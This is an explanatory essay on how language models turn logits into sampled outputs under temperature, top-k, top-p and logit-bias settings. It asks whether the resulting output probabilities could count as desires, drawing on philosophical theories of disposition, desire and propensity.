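# Output Probabilities and Desire: Can a Language Model's Tendency to Say or Do Something Amount to Wanting It?

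## How does a language model pick its words, and what do the sampling settings change?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a random draw settles which one does. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. The probabilities depend on the model, the text so far, and a few settings outside the model, the best known of which is temperature. Suppose someone offers a model three tasks (write a poem, write a summary, fill in a table) and asks in one word which it would like. It answers "poem" about two times in three at one temperature and every time at another, though the model and the question are the same. Many philosophers hold that to want something is, at least in part, to be disposed to act in certain ways, and a two-in-three chance of answering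 "poem" looks like a disposition of some kind. Whether that disposition could amount to wanting to write a poem depends first on where the probability comes from.

### From a prompt to a word

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens and feeds them to the network, a very large calculation whose internal numbers, called weights, stay fixed after training. The network then produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. A logit can be positive or negative, and it means little on its own because only the differences between logits affect the model's behaviour. Adding 5 to every logit would leave that behaviour unchanged.

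A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Mistral AI's *Temperature*, a page of documentation from the French model developer, gives the formula with temperature built in:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between scores. At T = 1, raising a token's logit by one multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.72. The name "temperature" comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution, a formula of the same shape, gives the chance that a system at a given temperature is in a state with a given energy.

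Finally, the sampler, a small piece of software that runs after the network, draws a token. It generates a random number between 0 and 1. Imagine the tokens laid end to end along a line, each taking up a length equal to its probability. The sampler picks the token where the number lands and adds it to the text. The network then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the sampler draws again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

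A whole answer is therefore the outcome of many draws, and even a single word can take several. Mistral AI gives an example in which a small model, Mistral 7B, is asked to name the best mythical creature in one word. At temperature zero the answer is always "Dragon". At 0.2 the model can also draw the token "Un", presumably as the start of "Unicorn". The third most likely token is "Drag", which is probably another way of starting "Dragon". So the chance of getting the answer "Dragon" is the sum of the chances of all the token sequences that spell it. The useful quantity is the output probability, the chance that a model, given a prompt and sampling settings, produces an output of a stated kind. If what matters is which task the model picks, "Poem", "A poem" and "The poem, please" would all count as outputs of one kind.

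### What temperature does

To keep the arithmetic small, let "poem", "summary" and "table" each be a single token, let their logits be 2, 1 and 0, and ignore every other token. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Other temperatures give other numbers from the same three logits:

| Temperature | "poem" | "summary" | "table" | Odds of "poem" against "summary" |
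|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | grow without limit |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 7.39 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.72 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.65 to 1 |
| very high | nearly 1/3 | nearly 1/3 | nearly 1/3 | nearly even |

"Poem" is the most probable token in every row because temperature cannot change the order of the tokens. Dividing two numbers by the same positive T never changes which is larger, and neither does taking exponentials. Temperature does change how far one token leads another. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, leaving p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so the log-odds of token i against token j are (z_i − z_j) / T. For "poem" against "summary", the log-odds are 1 at T = 1, 2 at T = 0.5 and 0.5 at T = 2. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every pair of tokens.

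Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of single next tokens by probability, but it can change the ranking of longer answers. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, often summed over several token sequences that give the same answer.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually drops the draw and takes the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding. It is also where the probabilities were heading anyway, as Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, point out: as T approaches zero, the whole distribution collapses onto the top token. (In practice a little variation can survive even at zero, for reasons that lie in the hardware and the way servers process requests.)

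No temperature is clearly the true one. T = 1 is a natural reference point, because the logits then go into the softmax unscaled, and Mistral AI calls the probabilities at that setting the original distribution. But a second network with logits of 4, 2 and 0 would give exactly the same probabilities at T = 2 as the first gives at T = 1, so nobody could tell the two apart by counting their answers to the question about tasks.

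The effect of a temperature change depends on the gap between the logits. With a gap of 1, going from T = 1 to T = 2 lowers the odds from 2.72:1 to 1.65:1. With a gap of 10, the same change lowers them from about 22,000:1 to about 148:1, and somebody who asked the question fifty times would most likely see no difference. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran twelve models at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 1.9. Scores on a summarising test varied across temperatures by as much as 154 per cent among models of 1 to 4 billion weights, but by no more than 4.4 per cent among models of 40 to 80 billion. This is indirect evidence at best, because they scored the quality of the answers rather than recording which option a model picked. One possible explanation is that larger models have wider gaps between their logits.

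### Cutting the list short

Other settings remove tokens from the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. In both cases, the sampler then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

With top-p at 0.9 and T = 1, "poem" alone falls short at 0.665, but "poem" and "summary" together reach 0.910, so "table" drops out and the other two become 0.731 and 0.269. "Table" used to come up about once in eleven tries and now never does, although the network still gives it the same logit. At a top-p of 0.5, "poem" is enough by itself, so the model gives that answer every time, with the temperature still at 1. A top-k of 1 has the same effect, and an older Google guide, *Experiment with parameter values*, treats that setting as another name for greedy decoding.

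The order in which the sampler applies these rules also matters. In that guide, top-k comes first, then top-p, and temperature enters only in the final selection. Suppose that T = 2 and top-p is 0.9. If top-p is applied to the unscaled probabilities, it removes "table", and temperature then gives "poem" a probability of 0.622 and "summary" 0.378. If temperature is applied first, "poem" and "summary" together reach only 0.814, which is below the 0.9 threshold, so "table" stays in with a probability of 0.186. An engineer's choice of order therefore determines whether "table" can be picked at all, even though the network and both settings are the same.

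None of these rules can put "summary" ahead of "poem", but a setting called a "logit bias" can. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes it as a number between −100 and 100 that the user assigns to a token and the software adds to that token's logit before sampling. According to the page, biases between −1 and 1 slightly change a token's chances, while the extreme values should ban it or force it. A bias of −2 on "poem" lowers its logit to 0, level with "table", and makes "summary" the most likely token, with a probability of 0.576. The model's weights again stay the same. A setting that changes the probabilities can therefore shrink or widen the leading token's lead, remove a token from the options, or put a different token in the lead.

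### Who controls the settings now

For some years, developers could usually set the temperature themselves when they used a model through its maker's API, the interface that lets other programs send it prompts. OpenAI still lists the setting, with a range from 0 to 2, but says that support differs by model. Developers can largely no longer change it on the companies' leading models of 2026.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless "reasoning effort", which controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" option, so their users cannot set a temperature. Users of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can set one, but only for answers without reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, any request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature,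 top-p or top-k returns an error, as it already did on Claude Opus 4.7.

Google deprecated the same three settings on 21 July 2026. According to Google's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the API ignores them on that model, and the change applies to all future Gemini releases. That includes Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* confirms that the servers ignore them, but its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page still lists defaults: temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64. If those values are in force, all three tasks in the example could still be drawn, because the combined probability of "poem" and "summary" is below 0.95.

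According to documentation from May 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI likewise fixed temperature and top-p on its model kimi-k2.6. Users could change the settings on its older models, whose default temperatures ranged from 0.0 on one series to 1.0 on another. A user who kept the defaults would have gotten greedy decoding from the first series and varied output from the second.

When a company fixes the temperature, the frequencies users see reflect the company's choice as well as the network's logits. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove both the temperature setting and the options that return token probabilities. On models that always reason, outsiders can therefore estimate an output probability only by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This is slow and imprecise. If the true probability is 0.665, a hundred repeats give an estimate with a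 standard error of about 0.05. Anyone who wants to vary the temperature can run models with public weights on their own machines, as Li and colleagues did.

Users of the newest models can set the amount of reasoning. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists three levels: low, medium and high. This matters for the example because a reasoning model may write several hundred tokens about the three tasks before it names one. Sampling can send that text down different paths, and once it reaches "so I'll take the poem", the final word is nearly certain. Sampling then affects the choice mainly through the earlier reasoning, and the output probability of "poem" is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could have led to it.

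### The vocabulary of dispositions

Asking whether such a probability is a disposition requires the terms philosophers use for simpler things. A disposition is a property of being such as to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from, is a fragile glass. The glass is the bearer of the disposition, striking it is the stimulus, and breaking is the manifestation. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because the disposition concerns what would happen if it were struck. The simplest analysis therefore says that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass wrapped in packing material is a problem for this definition, because it would not break if struck, but most people would agree that it is still fragile. Philosophers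 call the packing a mask. If a glass always breaks when struck, as long as nothing like a mask interferes, its disposition is called sure-fire.

In the example of the three tasks, the question is the stimulus and the answer "poem" is the manifestation. The simple analysis fits well under greedy decoding, because the model answers "poem" when asked, much as the unwrapped glass breaks. At T = 1, the analysis does not clearly settle whether the model is disposed to answer "poem". The model gives a different answer one time in three, so it is not true that it would answer "poem" if asked, or that it would answer something else.

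## What kind of disposition would a desire have to be?

Even if a two-in-three chance of answering "poem" counts as a disposition to give that answer, the model might not want to write a poem. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but that doesn't mean she wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives this example as a problem for the simplest action-based theory, on which an organism desires something if it is disposed to act to bring it about. Action-based theories are still the most widely held, and their defenders have tried to specify which dispositions count as desires.

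### Stalnaker's definition, clause by clause

The usual starting point is the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition in *Inquiry* (1984), on which someone who desires that P is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if their beliefs were true. If Janet wants a yellow mango, for example, she is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Going to the fridge fits the definition even if there are no mangoes in it, because it would have got her one if she had been right.

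Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) defends a similar view, on which a desire that P disposes its owner to do whatever he or she believes is likely to bring P about. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe desires, on Smith's account, as bundles of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. The notes also warn that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then it is trivially true that there is a desire behind every action. Similarly, something in a language model's network makes "poem" likely, but calling it a desire adds nothing unless it meets further conditions, several of which appear in Stalnaker's definition.

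First, P is an outcome, such as Janet's having a mango, whereas the probability of 0.665 is for a string of text, or a kind of string, that fits several outcomes equally well. The model might be disposed to bring it about that it writes a poem, that the user gets a poem, that the user is pleased, or merely that the word "poem" appears. These dispositions would lead to different behavior only in other situations. If the user labels the tasks A, B and C, with the poem as A, or asks in French, the model has to output a different string to get to write the poem. A model that wants to write a poem should then answer "A" or "poème", and we can't tell from the 0.665 for the original question whether this model would.

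A desire also has to combine with beliefs about how to get what is wanted. Suppose the user adds that the form is faulty, so that anyone who picks "poem" gets the table and anyone who picks "table" gets the poem. A model that wanted to write a poem, and understood and believed this, would now answer "table". A model that merely tended to produce the word "poem" after questions of this sort would answer "poem" as often as before. The two models could differ in this way even if both had answered "poem" exactly two times in three before the fault.

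Stalnaker also defines belief in terms of desire. Roughly, a person who believes something is disposed to act in ways that would usually get them what they want if that belief and their other beliefs were true. A single action therefore fits many combinations of belief and desire. The answer "poem" makes sense for a model that wants to write a poem and thinks the form works, but also for one that wants to fill in a table and thinks the labels are swapped. This is why, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), anyone who holds such a theory has to check a system's whole set of behavioural dispositions. Measuring one output probability, even precisely, covers only one of them.

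In Stalnaker's sentence, "tend" applies to the link between the action and the outcome. Going to the shop usually gets Janet a mango, though the shop may have just closed. The sampler's randomness comes earlier, between the question and the action, so "tend" does not cover it. Philosophers normally deal with failures to act by adding that a disposition shows itself only when other things are equal. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (2021), Pineda-Oliva gives the standard cases: the person is asleep, the right circumstances have not come up, or a stronger desire overrides this one. None of these obviously describes the one time in three when the model answers something else, since the question is the same and nothing has interfered. If a stronger desire to write a summary were responsible, it is unclear why it should override the other only about one time in four. So the definition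 does not settle whether a propensity, meaning a disposition that comes with a probability, is enough for being "disposed".

In *Whimsical Desires*, Tony Milligan objects to defining the triggering conditions for human dispositions too broadly. If the conditions are broad enough, everyone who desires something has the matching disposition, because they would bring it about if they could. The problem is worse for language models. A model would produce almost any sentence under some combination of prompt and settings, so a claim about what it is disposed to do has little content until someone specifies the circumstances.

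### A profile of dispositions

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) requires more than a disposition to act. On his account, having an attitude is mainly a matter of matching a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of someone with that attitude. The cluster includes behaviour, feelings, and "cognitive" dispositions such as drawing certain conclusions or forming related attitudes. A post on downes.ca (2024) gives the example of wanting a beer. Someone who wants one is disposed to go to the fridge, to feel disappointed if there is none left, and to plan on fetching one at the next commercial break. These dispositions vanish once the beer arrives, so a desire can be brief. If a model's dispositions lasted only for one conversation, that would not by itself rule out desire.

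A language model's unusual construction would not rule out its having desires. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who trade gold for molybdenum, plan how to get more of it and feel pleased when they succeed. He argues that they value molybdenum over gold even if they turn out to be made of balsa wood.

The match with a stereotype can be partial. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Alfred, a manager who owes his career to an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred is disposed to react gratefully if Bertie turns up looking rumpled and ungratefully if Bertie turns up looking sleek. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful. A model that answers "poem" two times in three is a different case, because its answers vary even when the circumstances stay the same, while Alfred's reactions depend on how Bertie looks. The frequency of that answer also doesn't measure how closely the model matches the whole stereotype.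 At a temperature near zero, the model would answer "poem" every time and could still lack all the other dispositions in the stereotype.

Schwitzgebel allows that a person can have a disposition but seldom show it. Someone disposed to interpret colleagues' remarks charitably might fail to do so in most actual cases, as long as something such as sleep or a foul mood excuses each failure. It is hard to say whether an unlucky draw could be such an excuse, because the draw is part of how the model normally works. Following Gilbert Ryle, Schwitzgebel also distinguishes kinds of disposition that people conflate in ordinary talk. A vase may be liable to break but not likely enough to break to be called prone to it. Similarly, a model that answers "table" one time in eleven is perhaps liable to give that answer but hardly prone to it. Different attitudes may require different kinds of disposition.

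### Radio Man

The best-known counterexample to the action-based theory comes from Warren Quinn (1993), who imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw turned off. He would not do this to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought that such a state gives a person no reason to turn on radios. Philosophers who agree, among them Graham Oddie, conclude that this "Radio Man" does not want to turn them on, because he has no sense that doing so is good.

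Defenders of the action-based theory can reply that belief does not guide Radio Man's reaching. Nothing in Quinn's description suggests that he would buy batteries for a dead radio or ask a friend to press a switch he could not reach. If he would not, he fails Stalnaker's definition and is not a counterexample to it. Oddie's version of the case, which appears in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), gives belief some role. A demon plants a chip in Radio Man's brain, and he turns on any radio within reach whenever he believes that he can. The belief triggers his action but does not help him choose how to get the radio on, because he only ever does one thing.

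Pineda-Oliva describes a variant that restores the choice of means. The demon gives the man a disposition to be in noisy places, so in a quiet room he turns on the radio, opens the windows to let in traffic noise, or sings. Pineda-Oliva expects nobody to object to saying that this man wants noise, which seems right. But Pineda-Oliva also holds that Quinn's original Radio Man wants to turn on radios. On this view, the case looks odd only because he does it for its own sake, as somebody might follow a bird's flight. If he says he detests turning on radios, he is like an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it.

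This second verdict is hard to reconcile with what Pineda-Oliva says about habits. A habit, such as pacing when the phone rings, is a stereotyped response to one kind of stimulus, while a desire, such as wanting to visit Canada, can show itself in many different situations and actions. By that test, the noise-lover has a desire and Quinn's Radio Man has something closer to a habit. The reply about belief therefore handles Radio Man's case better than the claim that he does want to turn on radios.

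The *Introduction* to the collection *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017) summarises a chapter in which Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply differently. They argue that adding that Radio Man thinks turning on radios is good would not help, since that opinion would be as baffling as the behaviour. He may instead lack wider dispositions, such as one to form long-term plans or policies.

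Judged by its output rate alone, the model resembles the original Radio Man with a chip that works two times in three. A more reliable chip would not turn him into the noise-lover. Likewise, lowering the temperature until the model always answers "poem" would remove the randomness without adding any of the noise-lover's flexibility.

### The tennis player who expects to double-fault

Dennis Stampe's objection (1986) is harder to answer, because in his example a belief about means does produce the behaviour. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and this belief makes the player tense up and serve that way. The player is therefore disposed to act in a way that would cause a double fault if the belief were true, but does not want one.

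Some philosophers answer that a desire is a state whose function is to bring about its own satisfaction, whether or not it disposes anybody to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Causing double faults is not the function of a belief about double faults, so the player's state is not a desire. One could also answer within Smith's version that the player is not disposed to do whatever would produce a double fault, since the player has no inclination to serve the ball straight into the ground. Ashwell (2014) suggests that newer work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind objections to the dispositional view in general.

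A language model could behave like the tennis player. Suppose a user writes "whatever you do, don't pick the poem", and mentioning the poem makes the model more likely to answer "poem". The model would have responded to information about the poem, but this would be poor evidence of a desire. How often a model gives an answer does not show what function, if any, the underlying state has. Two networks could answer "poem" equally often even if training favoured that answer in one and produced it as a side effect in the other.

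### Do desires explain actions the way fragility explains breaking?

People explain actions by citing desires, as in "Janet went to the shop because she wanted a mango". If desires are dispositions, this explanation should work like "the glass broke because it was fragile". In *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, Maria Alvarez examines the common view that a desire is a causal condition of the action, and argues that desires differ in an important way from the dispositions of inanimate things.

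A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, but people would not say that somebody wants a holiday if that person has never thought about holidays, looked forward to one or considered taking one. According to a thesis in Atheist Ethicist's *Desires 2008* (2018), a person has a desire at a given time only if the desire has shown itself in some way by then. Action is one such way, and Lauria and Deonna report that Alvarez also includes expressions of the desire, such as saying what one wants, and inner states such as anticipated pleasure. In *Are Character Traits Dispositions?*, Alvarez (2017) questions the broader assumption that conclusions about elasticity or radioactivity also apply to beliefs, desires and character traits.

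If Alvarez is right that a desire must have been manifested, an output probability cannot by itself be a desire. A newly trained network with fixed sampling settings has a definite chance of answering "poem" before anyone has asked it about the three tasks. But then two identical copies of a network would have the same dispositions, and one might still have a desire that the other lacked, simply because nobody had switched the other on. Someone who thinks that desires are just dispositions will find that hard to accept.

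Output probabilities also explain less than desires usually do. Janet's desire for a mango helps explain why she went to the fruit shop and not the bank. The model's chance of answering "poem" is 0.665 whether it goes on to answer "poem" or "summary", so that chance alone cannot explain why it gave one answer and not the other on a particular occasion.

### What other theories of desire require

Some theories define desire by pleasure rather than action. On these theories, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson holds that creatures with such feelings could have desires even if they had no dispositions to act. On this view, how often a model answers "poem" is at best indirect evidence of desire, and so is how often it writes that it would enjoy the task, since that sentence is also an output with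 a probability.

Oddie, and Stampe in later work, hold that to desire something is for it to appear good to the person who desires it. A high logit is not enough for that. In many sentences the most likely next token is "the", and nobody would infer that the word appears good to the model. Pineda-Oliva objects to the theory itself because a desire normally ends when the person believes it has been satisfied, but what they desired can still seem good to them. The action-based theory fits this pattern better, because people are not usually disposed to bring about what they think is already the case.

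Pineda-Oliva explains why someone who has just eaten chocolate still loves it: loving chocolate is a liking, a tendency to form desires for chocolate, and each of those desires ends when the person satisfies it. A steady rate of "poem" answers over hundreds of separate conversations looks more like a liking than a desire. If the model wants anything, it may form a desire to write a poem in some conversations and a summary in others. The probability would then measure how often each desire forms, not how strong it is.

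Timothy Schroeder's theory ties desire least closely to behaviour. According to Schroeder, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, the process by which rewards change its future behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, provided that it could represent things and learn in the right way. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, so we would have to look for this kind of learning in its training. The output rate might result from such learning, but the rate alone would not show whether the learning had involved any representation of poems.

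### Language agents and *AI Wellbeing*

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several of these theories to what they call language agents. A language agent combines a language model with software that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as text and feeds them back to the model. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their suggestions into the plan.

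Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for an agent's desire that P is a sentence in its memory stating that it desires P. That sentence leads to different actions depending on what else the agent has recorded, as Stalnaker's definition requires. They distinguish "narrow" dispositional theories, which mention only behaviour and cognition, from "wide" ones, which add conscious feelings. They conclude that all viable narrow theories imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. On wide theories, the answer depends on whether the agents are conscious. They note that, on Schwitzgebel's account of belief, an agent without feelings could still be a borderline case of a believer.

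They are more cautious about language models on their own, because it is not clear to them that these models have "stable enough desires to count as agents". They do not discuss randomness, sampling or temperature, so it is unclear what kind of stability they mean. If it means giving an answer at the same rate every time, any fixed network with fixed settings has it. If it means making the same choice every time, greedy decoding largely provides it. Stability across different wordings and situations would be more demanding, and neither fixed settings nor greedy decoding would guarantee it.

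The party also shows how a goal could stay fixed while the outputs that serve it vary. Sampling may affect how the agent words an invitation, and perhaps whom it visits first. But the goal remains in a file, and the software can add it to the prompt each time the agent plans. Nobody wrote down a comparable goal for the model that picks between a poem, a summary and a table. Whatever favours "poem" lies in the model's weights, and the user can see it only in how often the model picks "poem".

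Even for language agents, a disposition to act may not be all that matters. In discussing wellbeing, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it, and they cite Radio Man as a case of compulsion. One of their suggestions is that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only when it has reached that action by reasoning from its basic goals. A one-word answer of "poem", with no reasoning before it, would not meet this condition.

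In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) are more willing to credit chatbots themselves with desires, because they think desires, unlike conscious experiences, can be understood in fairly undemanding terms. They accept that if a model's behaviour breaks down under small changes to a task, we should be less confident that it has the mental capacity in question. But the failure is not conclusive, because it may have another explanation. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry", for instance, because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. So if "poem" stopped being the favourite when the user listed the tasks in a different order, that would be evidence against a desire but would not rule one out. It is less clear how to treat a change of answer that comes from the sampler, because the task has not changed at all.

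## What is a propensity, and how does it differ from an ordinary disposition?

A propensity is a disposition that comes with a probability. An unwrapped glass, which has an ordinary disposition to break, breaks whenever someone hits it hard enough. A radium atom has a propensity to decay, so it may or may not decay within the next hour, even if nothing interferes with it. The philosopher Karl Popper made the term common in the 1950s, when he wanted to explain how a single coin toss or a single atom could have a probability of its own.

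### Why Popper proposed propensities

Popper had earlier held that a probability is a frequency. On that view, the probability of a six is the share of sixes in a long sequence of throws, so a single throw has a probability only because it belongs to a sequence. *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (Eagle 2004) retells the example Popper used against this view in 1959. A loaded die has a 1/4 probability of landing six. Someone throws it thousands of times and mixes in one or two throws of a fair die. The share of sixes in the whole sequence is very close to 1/4, so the frequency view gives the fair die's throws that probability too, even though their probability of landing six is surely 1/6.

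One could reply that the sequence shouldn't mix two dice. Popper agreed, because he thought we can learn about probability from a sequence only if the same physical conditions generate every result in it. The probability then belongs to those conditions, so a die can have a probability even if someone throws it once and destroys it, or nobody ever throws it.

Popper also argued, in a 1957 paper, that quantum physics needed probabilities like this. In the double-slit experiment, physicists can send electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two slits, and closing one slit changes where an electron is likely to land. Popper concluded that the chances belong to the whole arrangement and are as physically real as forces. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had made a similar suggestion in 1910, when he said that a die has a "would-be" and compared it to a person's habit.

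### Three accounts of one loaded die

Popper's papers left unclear exactly what a propensity is a disposition to do, and later philosophers gave different answers. Suppose a die is loaded so that its probability of landing six is 0.3.

On the single-case reading, which Ronald Giere defended in the 1970s, the die has a tendency of strength 0.3 to land six. Strictly, the tendency belongs to the die, the thrower and the table together. It is present on every throw, even when the die lands two and does not manifest it. Defenders of this reading can't explain "strength 0.3" as "happens with probability 0.3", because probability is what they are trying to explain. Eagle sketches two alternatives. The strength could be the proportion of the most similar possible situations in which the die lands six, or it could be a basic feature of the laws of nature with no further explanation.

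On the long-run reading, which Donald Gillies developed in *Philosophical Theories of Probability* (2000), the set-up is disposed to produce sixes with a frequency near 0.3 over many throws. This reading has the advantage that people can test it by throwing the die, but the frequency they get might not be near 0.3. In a thousand throws there is about a 96 per cent chance that the share of sixes will fall between 0.27 and 0.33, but any sequence is possible, including a thousand sixes. Jacob Rosenthal presses this point in *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability*. Since no link between probability and frequency holds without exception, the most anyone can say is that the frequency will very probably be near 0.3, which explains probability by using the word "probably".

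In *The Matter of Chance* (1971), Hugh Mellor treats the propensity as a sure-fire disposition, which the die manifests on every throw. Each throw manifests a whole distribution of chances, with 0.3 for six and, if the load affects the other faces equally, 0.14 for each of them. A throw that lands two therefore manifests the disposition just as fully as one that lands six. Mellor originally tied this to reasonable belief, so that the propensity is whatever makes it right to be 30 per cent confident of a six. Eagle accepts that a throw may fully display the distribution even though an observer cannot read it off that throw. But Eagle objects that Mellor does not explain why the die's physical features fix this distribution, with 0.3 for six rather than 0.2, if the propensity is supposed not to depend on what happens in other throws.

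### Separating the propensity from the number

All three accounts were meant to explain what probabilities are. Suárez (2017), in *The Chances of Propensities*, argues that this was a mistake and distinguishes three things. A propensity is a property of an object or set-up, such as being loaded. A chance is the number that goes with each possible result, which scientists represent as a probability in a statistical model. A frequency is how often a result occurs when they count. The loaded die's propensity explains why the chance of a six is 0.3, and 304 sixes in a thousand throws would be evidence for that chance. Suárez traces this view to Peirce in *Propensities and pragmatism*.

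Suárez writes the relation as P_a(b), where a is the propensity and b is a possible result. The propensity is a subscript because it fixes the probabilities of the results but has no probability itself in that distribution. If someone files down a corner of a die, the die's propensity changes from a to c, and P_c(six) may differ from P_a(six).

This notation leaves open whether the die determines its chances with certainty, as Mellor thought, or determines the result only up to a probability, as in the single-case reading. Suárez thinks both are legitimate ways of talking and that a good account should allow for either. Whichever is right, separating the disposition from the probability is useful for the question about desire because it stops us from treating 0.3 as the disposition itself, when two dice can have that same probability because of quite different physical features.

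### Why "if thrown, it would land six" is not true

On the simple analysis of dispositions, the loaded die is disposed to land six when thrown only if it would land six if thrown. Eagle, following Richard Jeffrey, points out that if a coin might land heads and might land tails, then it is false that it would land heads and false that it would land tails. Likewise, the loaded die might land six and might land two, so "if thrown, it would land six" and "if thrown, it would not land six" are both false. The simple analysis therefore implies that the die is not disposed to land six. A higher chance of six would not change this, since even a die with a 0.9 chance of landing six might land on another face.

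Robert Stalnaker, whose definition of desire the previous section discussed, has a different theory of conditionals. To evaluate "if thrown, it would land six", we consider the possible situations in which somebody throws the die and pick the one most like the actual situation. But a situation in which it lands six and one in which it lands two seem equally similar to ours. Suárez notes that the conditional has no definite truth value when there is such a tie. The simple analysis needs the conditional to be true, so the die fails the test on this theory too.

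One way to keep the simple analysis is to put the chance into the conditional and say that if somebody threw the die, it would have a 0.3 chance of landing six. That is true, but it changes the manifestation from landing six to having a certain chance of landing six, which is Mellor's sure-fire disposition again. It doesn't show that the die is disposed to land six. Another option is to say that the die would land six in 30 per cent of the most similar situations, but then "would" no longer means what it meant for the glass.

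This problem about conditionals arises because ordinary dispositions and propensities can fail to show for different reasons. When a fragile glass is struck and survives, something has usually masked its fragility, such as packing, and the glass would break if struck without it. On the single-case reading, a die thrown again in the same circumstances could land differently even with every mask removed. The usual "other things being equal" clause therefore does not cover a failure due to chance alone.

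In practice it can be hard to tell the two apart. Eagle imagines a coin that is biased towards heads but also has a propensity to prevent heads, and the two balance exactly, so heads and tails come up equally often. Anyone who tossed it would think it was an ordinary fair coin. Similarly, a moderate rate of some behaviour could come from a modest propensity or from a stronger one that something regularly blocks, and counting how often the behaviour occurs won't show which. To find out, an investigator would have to find the blocker and remove it. This wouldn't work for Eagle's coin, because the preventer is part of the coin's own propensity, so nobody can remove it and leave the rest.

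### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985 Paul Humphreys argued that propensities cannot be probabilities. An event can have a probability given either an earlier or a later event, but a tendency to produce something works only forward in time.

Suppose somebody puts the loaded die in a bag with a fair one, draws one without looking, and throws it. It lands six. How probable is it that the person drew the loaded die? Before the throw the answer was 0.5. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, now gives:

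`P(loaded | six) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1/6) = 9/14 ≈ 0.643`

Anyone who sees the six and bets on which die was drawn should use the probability 0.643. But if every conditional probability is a propensity, then the six has a tendency of strength 0.643 to make it the case that the person drew the loaded die a moment earlier. It has no such tendency, because the draw was over before the die landed. Nor can 0.643 be the strength of the set-up's tendency to yield the loaded die. That should be 0.5 whether or not a six came later, which contradicts the 0.643 that the rules of probability give for the cases in which a six did come.

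Humphreys used the example of photons and a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Suppose a photon has a 0.5 chance of reaching the mirror. Only a photon that reaches the mirror can pass through it, so the probability that a photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. But passing through cannot have raised the photon's earlier propensity to reach the mirror from 0.5 to 1. Humphreys later restated the argument in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* and described the example as representative of any system with propensities between 0 and 1.

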